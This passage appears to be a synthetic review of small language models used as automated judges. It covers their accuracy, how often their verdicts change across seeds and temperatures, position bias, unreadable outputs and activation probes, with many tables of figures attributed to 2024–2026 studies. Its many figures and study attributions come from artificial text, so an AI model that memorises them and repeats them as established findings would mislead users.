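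The table reports Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the items in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Judge | Accuracy with reference, ten tokens | SummEval, against humans | MT-Bench, against large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 67.9% | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 73.9% | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.1% | 0.22 | 0.27 |
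| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.7% | 0.32 | −0.07 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79.8% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 88.2% | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.6% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.8% | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.5% | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.6% | 0.52 | 0.22 |

Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B grade well when they have a reference, but their MT-Bench scores are almost unrelated to those of the large models. With only 80 conversations, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.1 in either direction, so the order of the judges with correlations near zero is meaningless. SummEval is a firmer test because it has 20 times as many items and includes human scores. The two smallest judges' scores are almost unrelated to the human scores there too, and the highest correlation for any judge is 0.52.

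A judge can have high accuracy even when it does little better than chance. When Laddha and colleagues reduced the MT-Bench scores to "4 or above" and "below 4", Qwen2.5-1.5B agreed with the large models 70% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.02. Several other judges with correlations near zero also agreed 68% to 70% of the time, probably because about that share of the large models' scores were 4 or 5.

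*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested five specialised judges based on Jev, a recent model for making choices and giving scores. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot answers, all five did worse than a program that always predicted the same score.

Even a 14B model can be inconsistent when it compares open-ended texts. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) used one such model, Phi-4, to pick the better of two continuations of a web page or call them about equal. Phi-4 judged each pair in both orders, and its two verdicts agreed 77% of the time, well above what random picks would give.

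### When a difference is obvious to everyone else

Comparing writing styles can test whether an obvious difference is enough for a judge to choose correctly. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave judges a sample of someone's writing and asked which of two other texts was closer to it in style. In the easiest version, one text was by the same author and of the same kind as the sample, while the other was a different kind of writing, such as song lyrics instead of an email. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right 96% of the time, and BLEU, a simple formula that counts shared words and phrases, was right 87% of the time.

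Llama-3.1-8B scored 16% and the smaller Ministral-3B scored 29%. These scores are far below 50% mainly because the judges could also answer "Both" or "None", which counted as wrong. Without those options, Llama-3.1-8B scored 53% on the easiest version. On the two harder versions, it scored 49% when the texts were of the same kind and 51% when a language model had written both. With 572 comparisons in each version, none of these last three scores differs reliably from 50%.

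So a small judge can be at chance on a difference that a word-counting formula usually detects. The writing sample didn't raise it above chance either. The judge can't match a candidate directly against a sample of someone's style, as it could with the answer to a maths problem, so it has to work out which features matter.

### Spotting harmful content

In safety checks, a judge often has to label a single reply. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 general-purpose models on 534 items. For most items, the model had to decide whether a reply was harmful, illegal, damaging to a brand or otherwise undesirable. The rest concerned similarity of meaning and factual correctness. One human annotator assigned the labels, which were roughly balanced.

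Many of the smallest models failed in the first round, before the researchers looked at their verdicts. To pass, a model had to produce valid JSON, a machine-readable format, in at least 90% of its replies. Of the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, only Qwen2.5 1.5B passed.

The second round used the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are justified (precision) with the share of bad replies that the judge catches (recall):

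$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Models below 9 billion parameters needed a score of at least 0.85, which only Qwen2.5 7B reached. Larger models generally had to exceed 0.9. Biskupski and Kleber found strong agreement with the human labels mainly in GPT-4o, which scored up to 0.96, in models with at least 32 billion parameters, and in a few smaller ones such as Qwen2.5 14B.

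This is a stricter test than beating chance. With balanced labels, a judge that calls everything harmful scores 0.67, and a coin scores 0.50. A model that scored 0.80 would have failed the second round even though its judgments were quite informative. The study is therefore better evidence about which models are good enough to use than about which ones guess. Its samples were also small, with 34 items on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

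Larger models did not always do better. Gemma 2 9B met the threshold, but Gemma 2 27B and Mixtral 8x7B did not. ShieldGemma, a family of safety filters with 9B and 27B versions, did about as well as random guessing on these custom tasks. Among the models that met the threshold, smaller ones such as Gemma 2 9B repeated their verdicts at temperature 0 more reliably than GPT-4o, although GPT-4o was more accurate.

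### What pushes a small judge toward chance?

Lacking a usable reference has the clearest effect on how close small judges come to chance. Given a correct answer, a model with at least 1.7 billion parameters can grade by matching, which it often does well. Smaller models can fail even at matching. A reference also helps less when the judge has to interpret it, as with the writing samples.

Whether a task is open-ended matters less than the correlations suggest. Qwen3-1.7B gets 86% of RewardBench's Chat pairs right, and those are open-ended too. It struggles on Chat Hard, where the better answer is less obvious. MT-Bench scoring is probably hard for a similar reason, because most of the conversations seem to have earned high marks and the judge has to rank good answers against one another.

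A checkable answer helps only if the judge can check it. Competition maths answers can be verified, yet Llama-3.1-8B accepts over 90% of the wrong ones when it isn't given a reference answer. JudgeBench shows that larger models can also misjudge answers when the tasks are difficult.

Most of these small judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer designs may change the thresholds. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports accuracies of 82% to 88% on the 11,943 pairs of the RM-Bench test for four decision models, which choose an answer without writing out their reasoning. These models were built for judging, so you can't use their results to predict how a general-purpose model with fewer than 4 billion parameters will perform.

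## How often does the verdict change when only the seed changes?

A clean seed test gives a judge the same prompt many times, with the answers in the same order and the temperature above 0, and changes only the seed. Few published experiments do all of this. Some shuffle the answers between runs, others use temperature 0, where the seed has no effect, and one changes the prompt instead of the seed. Across these experiments, the share of verdicts that change between two runs ranges from zero to about 37%.

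### One hundred seeds, three small judges

*Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, 2024) is one of the oldest studies and has the cleanest design. It tested three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 55 questions, one from every category of three benchmarks: BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks), SQuAD (reading comprehension) and MT-Bench. Each question came with five answers written by other small models. The judge had to give the letter of the best answer before explaining its choice, so the explanation couldn't influence the letter. The researchers shuffled the answers once per question, kept that order, and ran every prompt with 100 seeds at each of five temperatures.

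They report a statistic called McDonald's omega instead of flip rates. The table shows it at the highest temperature and at the lowest temperature above 0.

| Judge | BIG-Bench Hard, T = 1 | T = 0.25 | SQuAD, T = 1 | T = 0.25 | MT-Bench, T = 1 | T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-LM-7B | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
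| Gemma-1.1-7B | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

At temperature 0 every value is 1, because all 100 runs are identical. The MT-Bench figures fluctuate partly because that benchmark has only eight categories and so contributed only eight questions.

Omega comes from psychology, where researchers use it to check questionnaires. If ten questions all measure anxiety, a person's total score should mostly reflect how anxious that person is, and omega estimates the share of the variation in totals that does. In the judging experiment, each seed plays the part of a question on the questionnaire, and each benchmark question plays the part of a person:

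$$\omega = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2 + \sum_i \theta_i}$$

Here λ<sub>i</sub> measures how closely run *i* follows what the runs have in common, and θ<sub>i</sub> is the variance of that run's own noise. The full formula has another term for noise that several runs share, but that term is zero when the runs are independent.

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty use a common rule of thumb that treats omega values above 0.7 as acceptable and those below 0.5 as unacceptable. They conclude that Starling and Llama have questionable reliability. But the rule is far too lenient here, because omega describes the reliability of the total of all 100 runs, and most people run a judge once.

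### What omega implies for a single run

If all the runs are equally noisy, the Spearman–Brown formula converts the reliability of the total into the correlation *r* between two single runs:

$$\omega = \frac{100r}{1 + 99r} \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{\omega}{100 - 99\omega}$$

| Omega over 100 runs | Correlation between two single runs |
|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.007 |
| 0.70 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0.04 |
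| 0.99 | 0.50 |

Omega is a poor fit for lettered choices, so it is unsafe to read the values in the first table literally. Read that way, even the best value would mean that one run gives almost no information about the next, and that these judges are close to pure guessers.

One problem with omega is that it depends on where the shuffle puts the answers. It is calculated from numbers, so the letters A to E have to be converted to something like 1 to 5. Suppose a judge is split evenly between two answers on every question. If those answers are A and B on half of the questions and D and E on the other half, two runs have a correlation of 0.9. If they are always A and E, the correlation is 0, even though the judge changes its verdict just as often.

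A more serious problem is that position bias can make omega fall as the judge becomes steadier. A judge choosing between A and B might always lean towards A, by a margin of 1 on half of the questions and 2 on the other half. At temperature 1, two runs disagree 30% of the time, and omega over 100 runs is 0.79. At temperature 0.25, the judge picks A nearly every time, so two runs disagree only 2% of the time, but omega drops to 0.46. This happens because the verdicts hardly differ from one question to another, so the runs have little variation to share.

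Llama-3-8B shows the same pattern, with its omega on BIG-Bench Hard falling at every step as the temperature dropped from 1 to 0.25. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty take this as a sign that each judge needs its own temperature. But lowering the temperature makes the leading letter more likely, so repeated verdicts should agree more often. A preference for certain slots would explain the fall in omega without any loss of repeatability.

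The omegas for lettered choices therefore can't be converted into flip rates. They could come from judges that guess anew with each seed or from judges that rarely change a verdict but favor one slot.

A second experiment in the same paper avoids both problems. The same three judges, given the right answer in the prompt, labelled Vicuna-7B's answers to factual questions "correct" or "incorrect". Omega was about 0.99 for each judge. All three put Vicuna's accuracy at just under 4%, and this estimate barely changed between seeds.

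By the Spearman–Brown formula, an omega of 0.99 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.5 between single runs. With that correlation, if one run accepts 40 of 1,000 answers, the next accepts about 21 of the same answers and 19 different ones. The two runs still agree on 96% of the answers because they both reject nearly everything. So even when the judge has a reference answer, which few answers it accepts may depend heavily on the seed, although how many it accepts doesn't.

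### Two close answers, fifty runs

*The Coin Flip Judge?* directly reports changes in verdict. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, whose sizes OpenAI hasn't published, compared two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per pair at temperature 1. The pairs were deliberately close. When the judges scored the answers separately, the two sides averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
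|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |
| Pairs with no flips | 8 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| Pairs with a flip rate above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Mean flip rate at temperature 0 (10 runs) | 2.8% | 7.9% |

Very few pairs had flip rates near the mean. Both judges were steady on about half of the pairs and close to a coin flip on a few. Flip rates were below 5% for knowledge and roleplay questions, but reached 39% on coding for GPT-4o-mini and 32% on reasoning for GPT-4.1-mini. The judges also differed in which subjects made them unsteady. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on the two ethics questions, while GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 27% on them. With only two to four questions per subject, these differences could easily come from the particular questions.

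Shuffling the answers between runs mixes order effects into these figures, which matters most at temperature 0. If the experiment shuffled the answers there too, as its main protocol did, position bias alone could produce a flip rate like the 50% that GPT-4.1-mini reached on one pair. Shuffling could therefore explain many of the flips the paper attributes to rounding and batching.

It is also unclear what the label "A" means, because the paper uses it in some places for the answer shown first and in others for the answer that GPT-4o-mini wrote. If the experiment recorded positions, a low flip rate would mean that the judge kept choosing the same position, whichever answer was in it.

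The experiment also estimated how many votes it takes to match the majority verdict of all 50 runs, by drawing smaller samples from them. A single run matched that majority 86.6% of the time. Three votes raised this to about 90%, and it took 11 to reach 95%. On the 15 pairs with an average flip rate of at least 10%, it took 15 votes to reach 90%, and 50 weren't enough to reach 95%.

The steep rise follows from probability. If a judge picks one answer in 90% of its runs, the majority of three votes is that answer 97% of the time. If it picks the answer in only 60% of its runs, you need about 65 votes for the majority to be that answer 95% of the time. The less consistent the judge is on an item, the more votes you need, and those votes only improve your estimate of its usual verdict, which may be wrong.

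### Repeated scores

Pointwise scoring isolates sampling noise better because the judge sees only one answer, so answer order can't affect the score. In the same study, both judges also scored each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, and this noise made up 45% of all variation in scores. The average gap between the two answers in a pair was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Scoring each answer only once will therefore often put a close pair in the wrong order.

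Noise of this size does less harm when the replies differ widely. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 replies five times at each of three temperatures. Ten replies came from each of three widely spaced levels of the behavior under study. The typical standard deviation of a reply's five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. But the judge's average scores had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with the true levels at all three temperatures. Both the averaging and the wide spacing helped, so this result doesn't carry over to single scores for replies of similar quality.

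*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three larger open judges three times each at temperature 0.6. On SummaC, the judges decided whether a summary was factually consistent with its source. On MT-Bench, they chose between two conversations or called a tie. The paper measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.

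| Judge | Alpha on SummaC | Alpha on MT-Bench | Balanced accuracy on SummaC, single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 0.51 | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79% |

Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement. With two labels, chance disagreement can't exceed 50%, so the SummaC values mean that two runs disagreed on at most 34%, 19% and 11% of the summaries. On MT-Bench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs for 61.3% of the comparisons, whereas a judge guessing evenly among the three verdicts would do so for only 11%. When the three runs weren't unanimous, at least two of the three pairs of runs disagreed, so on average two runs disagreed on at least 26% of the comparisons.

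These rates are high, and none of the judges is small by this report's definition. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was the least consistent on both tasks, and its balanced accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When the judges scored summaries from 1 to 5, consistency also depended on the criterion. DeepSeek and Qwen were fairly consistent on coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges were unreliable on fluency.

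Haldar and Hockenmaier also turned sampling off and report that this made the judges less accurate. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 58.4% for Llama, 69.8% to 69.3% for DeepSeek and 79.4% to 79.2% for Qwen. These drops are no larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs of the same judge, so they don't establish a trade-off between repeatability and accuracy. They fit Li and colleagues' finding that temperature had little effect on accuracy with Gemma 3 27B.

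### When nobody sets the temperature

Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, an open-source program for safety evaluations from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The program called its judge without specifying a temperature or seed, so the company hosting the judge applied its default temperature of 1. Over 20 identical runs, disagreement between verdicts on the same item reached about 50% for items near the pass/fail line, the maximum possible with two verdicts.

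Setting the temperature to 0 made verdicts from hosted models more consistent but didn't guarantee the same verdict every time. In trials with two providers, the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed, even when Tamba allowed the judge to consider only the most probable token. Seven borderline items can't show how often ordinary verdicts change. Tamba adds that Anthropic has withdrawn the temperature setting from Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so users of those models can't use this remedy.

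In larger samples, changes at temperature 0 seem rare for many judges, at least when the verdict is a simple choice. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) asked 11 judges which of two replies was safer, using 2,303 pairs on subjects such as self-harm and misinformation. Repeated runs were nearly identical for most judges. The exceptions were Llama 3 70B, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, with changes of 3.1% to 5.7%.

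The rate also depends on how many verdicts are possible. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), a hosted model marked each of 1,151 structured physics questions five times at temperature 0 and gave the same mark every time on 89.4% of them. This share rose to 93.4% when the prompt included the correct solution and was 89.5% when it included a false one. When the model marked essays, no script received the same total in all five runs, and the totals typically varied by about three marks.

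The model's ranking of the essays stayed fairly similar from run to run, but it was almost unrelated to the human markers' ranking in every run.

### A random string in place of a seed

Users can still vary the prompt if a provider doesn't let them set a seed or temperature. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, describes a method called seed injection, which adds 64 random letters and digits to the judge's instructions, inside a tag that tells the model to ignore them. Each run gets a new string and uses temperature 0 where the provider allows it.

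Despite its name, seed injection uses a new string to shift the logits, whereas changing a sampling seed changes the random draw. Seed injection therefore measures how many verdicts are so close to a tie that meaningless text can change them. The researchers estimate that the resulting variation is similar to sampling at a temperature of about 0.5, without the risk that a random draw breaks the output format.

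One study tested nine leading commercial models with ten random strings per item, and also repeated the unchanged prompt ten times. With the strings, the verdict differed from the original in 2.4% of runs for Claude 4.6 Opus, the steadiest judge, and 11.8% for Grok-4.1 Reasoning, the least steady. Repeating the unchanged prompt also changed verdicts, from 1.1% of runs for Claude to 11.7% for Grok. The average across the nine judges was 6.8% with the strings and 4.9% without them, so most of the instability was present without the strings.

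Some of the plain repeats may not have used greedy decoding, because models that don't accept a temperature setting ran at their default. The task affected how often verdicts changed at least as much as the judge did. Random strings almost never changed a yes/no verdict on whether a political answer was hedged, but they changed about 15% of the yes/no safety verdicts on the AEGIS dataset. The researchers chose borderline items for most of the tasks, so verdicts would probably change less often in a typical workload.

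### Are small judges less steady?

There is little direct evidence that small judges change their verdicts more often than large ones when only the seed changes. None of the experiments above varies both the seed and the model's size while keeping everything else the same. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty changed only the seed, but their three judges were almost the same size. *The Coin Flip Judge?* used two models of unknown size, and *Jagged Judges* tested no small models.

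Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested a wider range of model sizes in *JudgeSense* but did not vary the seed. They sent each of 25 judges the same prompts twice, nearly always at temperature 0. The tasks were to decide whether a statement was true, score a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, pick the more relevant of two passages, and pick the better of two chatbot answers. The table shows the share of verdicts that changed for six of the judges.

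| Judge | Factuality | Coherence | Relevance | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% | 0% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 27.2% | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.0% | 22.0% | 4.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.4% | 2.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 0.8% | 7.4% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.8% | 25.8% | 3.2% | 10.4% |

Within the Qwen3 family, the larger judge's verdicts changed less often on every task. Formatting explains part of that difference, because an unreadable reply counted as a change. Qwen3-8B's replies were unreadable 8.2% of the time on relevance and 11.2% on preference, which probably accounts for most of its changes on those two tasks. Unreadable replies can't explain the coherence results, where they made up less than 1% of the total.

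Across model families, size is a poor guide to how steady a judge's verdicts are. Llama-3.1-8B was about as steady as Llama-3.3-70B and far steadier than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model. The highest rate of change in the study, 37%, came from a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash scoring coherence. With greedy decoding, these changes presumably come from rounding, batching or other differences on the servers, so two judges with equally narrow margins could differ in how steady they look because they ran on different servers.

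*JudgeSense* states in its abstract that parameter count doesn't predict stability within a family. That finding is about stability when the instructions are reworded, so it doesn't contradict the Qwen3 rows. Bellibatlu and colleagues counted how many more verdicts changed after rewording than on an exact repeat. On factuality, rewording lowered Qwen3's agreement by 6.0 percentage points at 8B, 4.2 at 14B and 4.4 at 32B. On relevance, it lowered agreement by 3.2, 0.4 and 3.6 points. These figures show no clear trend with size, but the method makes unsteady judges look better, because a judge that already disagrees with itself has less agreement to lose.

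Consistent scores on exact repeats can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave every summary the same coherence score both times it saw the same prompt, but a third of its scores changed when the researchers reworded the instruction.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested a larger and a smaller model from each of several families and did not find that the smaller judges were less steady. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o changed some of their verdicts between runs, while Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini changed almost none. In other families, such as Mistral's, both sizes were steady.

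*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how inconsistent the preferences of two Qwen3 judges were within pairs of answers, at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. Lower scores are better. On the harder of its two test sets, the 30B model scored between 0.41 and 0.42, while the 4B model scored about 0.38 at every temperature, varying by 0.001. The 4B model's score would probably have risen with temperature if sampling noise had been a major cause of its inconsistency. However, this measure doesn't isolate the effect of the seed, and position bias can hide changes in noise.

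The perfect repeatability of Shaik and colleagues' small judges can't settle the question either, because they used greedy decoding.

A direct test would run several sizes of one model family on the same items in the same order at temperature 1, with at least ten seeds per item. It would also have to count unreadable replies separately, since small models produce more of them.

The result of such a test is hard to predict. A small model that can't tell two answers apart will often change its verdict with the seed if its margin between them is narrow. But the margin may be wide for a reason unrelated to quality, such as Qwen3-0.6B's tendency to accept nearly every maths answer, and then a new seed would rarely change the verdict.

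## What decides the verdict when a small model cannot tell the answers apart?

A judge has to name a winner even when the difference in quality barely affects its verdict margin. The verdict then depends on something else, such as an answer's place in the prompt, a feature of the text unrelated to quality, the random draw, or how the parser handles a reply it can't read. A simple formula helps separate these causes.

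### A formula for the margin

This formula is an illustration and not a description of what happens inside a real model. It splits the verdict margin into one part that depends on position and one that depends on quality:

$$P(\text{choose first}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + s \cdot d)/T}}$$

Here *b* is the judge's bias toward the first slot, *d* is the difference in quality between the answers (positive if the first is better), *s* is the judge's sensitivity to that difference, and *T* is the temperature. The table compares three judges when the better answer is in each slot half the time.

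| Judge | Accuracy, T = 1 | Run-to-run disagreement, T = 1 | Swap flip rate, T = 1 | Accuracy, greedy | Swap flip rate, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality moves the margin by 2, no slot pull | 88% | 21% | 21% | 100% | 0% |
| Quality moves it by 0.2, no slot pull | 55% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Quality moves it by 0.2, slot pull of 1.5 | 53% | 30% | 70% | 50% | 100% |

The bottom two judges are equally bad at telling the answers apart, but a slot pull can make one of them look perfectly consistent. The judge without the pull behaves almost like a coin at temperature 1. The judge with the pull changes its verdict less often, and under greedy decoding it never does, because 1.5 outweighs 0.2 on every pair and it always picks the first slot.

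The 100% in the middle row is unrealistic. The formula gives that judge a tiny preference that always favors the better answer, so greedy decoding picks the better answer every time. Real judges such as Gemma 3 27B don't improve like this when the temperature drops.

The table leaves out any pull toward one of the answers for reasons unrelated to quality, such as its length. Suppose this pull varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 1 and stays with the same answer when the order is swapped. The judge in the middle row is then right on 54% of pairs at temperature 1. Under greedy decoding, it repeats every verdict but is right on 58% of pairs.

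Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, fitted a formula of this kind to real judges, replacing the single quality difference with 87 separately weighted attributes, such as clarity and correctness. For 19 judges with 4 billion parameters or more, the fitted formulas predicted about 82% of the judges' own choices. The weights describe what a judge tends to choose, but its internal computation may be quite different.

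In psychology, signal detection theory similarly separates sensitivity, the ability to tell the options apart, from the criterion, a general tendency to give one answer rather than another. When the better answer appears equally often in each position, a preference for one position can lower accuracy to 50%, but no further. A score reliably below 50% requires a preference for the worse answers.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports such a reversal. Commercial models judged whether people or AI had written German chat messages. Across random pairs of one human and one AI message, GPT-5.4-mini rated the AI message higher on the AI scale only 20% to 34% of the time, depending on the prompt. A general reluctance to answer "AI" would not explain this, because it would have lowered all the ratings together without changing their order.

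### Slot pulls in small judges

Cao and colleagues also asked 21 models which of two answers had more of each attribute, and showed every pair in both orders. The two smallest, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B, chose the answer in position B about 80% of the time. They chose the same answer in both orders in only 16.5% and 10.6% of comparisons, compared with 27% to 64% for the other models.

Choosing position B at random 80% of the time would select the same answer in both orders 32% of the time, more often than these two did. The position bias may have been nearly total for some attributes and weaker for others. Some replies may also have named neither answer, which counted as inconsistent.

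The preference for position B depends on the question, though. When asked to pick the better answer overall, Qwen3.5-2B agreed with the reference labels on 59.3% of 11,765 pairs. Each pair appeared in only one order for that question, so position may have raised or lowered the agreement rate, but the result suggests that the 2B model doesn't always just pick the answer in position B.

### When the prompt takes the place of the seed

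Shaik and colleagues measured swap flip rates under greedy decoding, where repeating 100 prompts had changed no verdicts.

| Judge | Swap flip rate, JudgeBench | Swap flip rate, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3% | 19.2% |

On JudgeBench, the smallest judge reverses its preference when the answers swap places as often as it would if it chose by flipping a fair coin. A constant bias toward one slot can't fully explain this. If it did, the judge would pick that same slot in every reversed pair, and the slot it picked in one order would help predict whether it would reverse in the other.

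The usual measure of such predictions is the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen reversed pair gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen stable one. Chance is 0.5. If the pull always favored the same slot, the chosen slot alone would give an AUROC of about 0.75, assuming that the stable verdicts are split evenly between the slots. Shaik and colleagues combined the chosen slot with the verdict margin, the judge's stated confidence and the difference in length, but reached only 0.58 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.51 for Llama-3.1-8B. The pull must therefore favor different slots on different pairs.

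This is probably because the judges wrote a short explanation before each verdict. Swapping the answers changes the prompt, which can lead to a different explanation, much as a new seed would at a higher temperature. If a judge chose independently in each order, with a 57% chance of being right each time, it would reverse its verdict on 49% of pairs and be right on 64% of the rest. Qwen3-1.7B came close to that, reversing 50.4%, and the four judges were right on 60% to 69% of the pairs they didn't reverse.

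If so, greedy decoding fixes the result of a biased coin toss for each prompt. Rerunning the prompt always gives the same verdict, but any change to the prompt may act as a new toss. The larger Qwen judges reverse their verdicts on fewer pairs, and this consistency could come from knowledge or from a stable preference for something irrelevant.

### Stable scores that people don't share

Pointwise scoring has no slots, but a judge can still favor particular scores or irrelevant features. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two locally run judges score 300 replies from 0 to 100, three times each. Nine people also scored the replies, which came from GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters.

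| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All three scores identical | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Correlation on factual questions | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Correlation on maths questions | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Average points above the human score | 23.0 | 9.5 |

Llama-3-8B repeated its scores more often but agreed less with people. Noise in the human scores can't explain the low correlations, because the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.97. Tiwari doesn't report the judges' temperature, so the identical scores may reflect wide margins or just a low temperature.

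The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.53 with each other, but only 0.275 and 0.340 with the human scores. If the judges had nothing in common except their agreement with people, their correlation with each other would be only about 0.09, the product of those two numbers. So both judges were responding to something that the human raters weren't. Length doesn't explain this, since its correlations with the judges' scores were only 0.09 and −0.11.

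### Models that say they picked at random

A model's explanation can be wrong about how it reached a verdict. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) made ten models choose between two options without enough information to decide. In one example, a school is hiring a maths teacher and the model must pick Mary or James. Some models wrote that they were choosing at random.

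The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and looked at cases where both replies mentioned choosing at random. Truly random picks would fall on the same option in both orders 50% of the time. A pull toward one slot lowers that share, and a preference for one option raises it.

In comparisons involving gender, the share of repeated choices was above 55% in 45 of the 50 combinations of ten models and five benchmarks, and below 45% in the other five. The low figures, such as 29% for Qwen2.5-32B on one benchmark, suggest a slot pull.

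Many of the figures fit a random choice weighted toward one option better than they fit the deterministic preferences Marcuzzi and colleagues describe. The smallest model, with 14 billion parameters, repeated its choice between 59% and 89% of the time, depending on the benchmark. If position has no effect and every question has the same odds, 59% corresponds to a 71–29 split between the options, and 89% to a 94–6 split.

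Keyword searches can misinterpret a model's output, so the researchers also told the models to answer randomly. On a benchmark of stereotypes, the 14B model still chose the stereotypical option about 73% of the time. A few larger models split their choices almost evenly, but a model that always picked the first option would too.

These were social-bias questions, and nine of the ten models had more than 14 billion parameters. Still, the results show why a judge's statement that two answers were equal and it picked one at random is poor evidence that the choice was random.

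### Replies that a program can't read

Format failures can also look like random verdicts. Shaik and colleagues required a three-line reply and used a pair only if the judge followed the format in both orders. On MT-Bench, Qwen3-8B followed it for 2,396 of 2,400 pairs, but Llama-3.1-8B for only 1,831. Since 99.4% of Llama's replies contained a verdict, the usual problem was the layout, not a missing choice.

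How those failures are counted affects how steady the judge looks. Shaik and colleagues exclude them and report a swap flip rate of 19% for Llama. If they counted every unusable pair as a flip, as *JEV-as-a-Judge* does, the rate would be about 38%. Qwen3-1.7B's rate would also be 38%, but nearly all of its flips would be real reversals.

Leaving out the failures can also distort the comparison. Shaik and colleagues compared the four judges only on pairs that were usable for all of them, which removed a quarter of the MT-Bench comparisons. If judges break the format more often on difficult pairs, the remaining pairs are easier and make the judges look better than they are.

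At temperatures above 0, a judge may also follow the format in one run and break it in the next. Suppose its preference never changes, but a random 6% of its replies are unreadable. If the program that reads the replies counts "unreadable" as a separate verdict, two runs will disagree 11% of the time. Recording A whenever the program can't find a letter is worse, because it adds a bias toward slot A that the model doesn't have.

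Unreadable replies, which counted as errors in Cao and colleagues' test, may also explain why Qwen3.5-0.8B scored only 47.9% there. A model that guessed evenly between two answers but gave unreadable replies 4% of the time would score about 48%.

### Does the model know more than it answers?

A judge may choose badly because it has no information about which answer is better, or because it fails to use the information it has. To tell these two cases apart, researchers look at activations, the numbers that each layer of a model computes for every token. A linear probe predicts a label from a weighted sum of these numbers. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples without changing the model.

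In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this method on small models and called it Representation-as-a-Judge. They had DeepSeek-V3, a large model, score answers to maths and science questions from 1 to 5 on five aspects, including logic and fluency. They then compared two ways of predicting those scores: asking a small model for a score, and training a probe or another simple classifier on its activations.

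The table shows the published F1 scores averaged over the five aspects and three datasets. Each score from 1 to 5 was equally common, so a judge that guessed uniformly at random would get an F1 of about 20%. A judge that always gave the same score would get about 7%.

| Model | Asked for a score | Predicted from activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% | 49% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18% | 52% |
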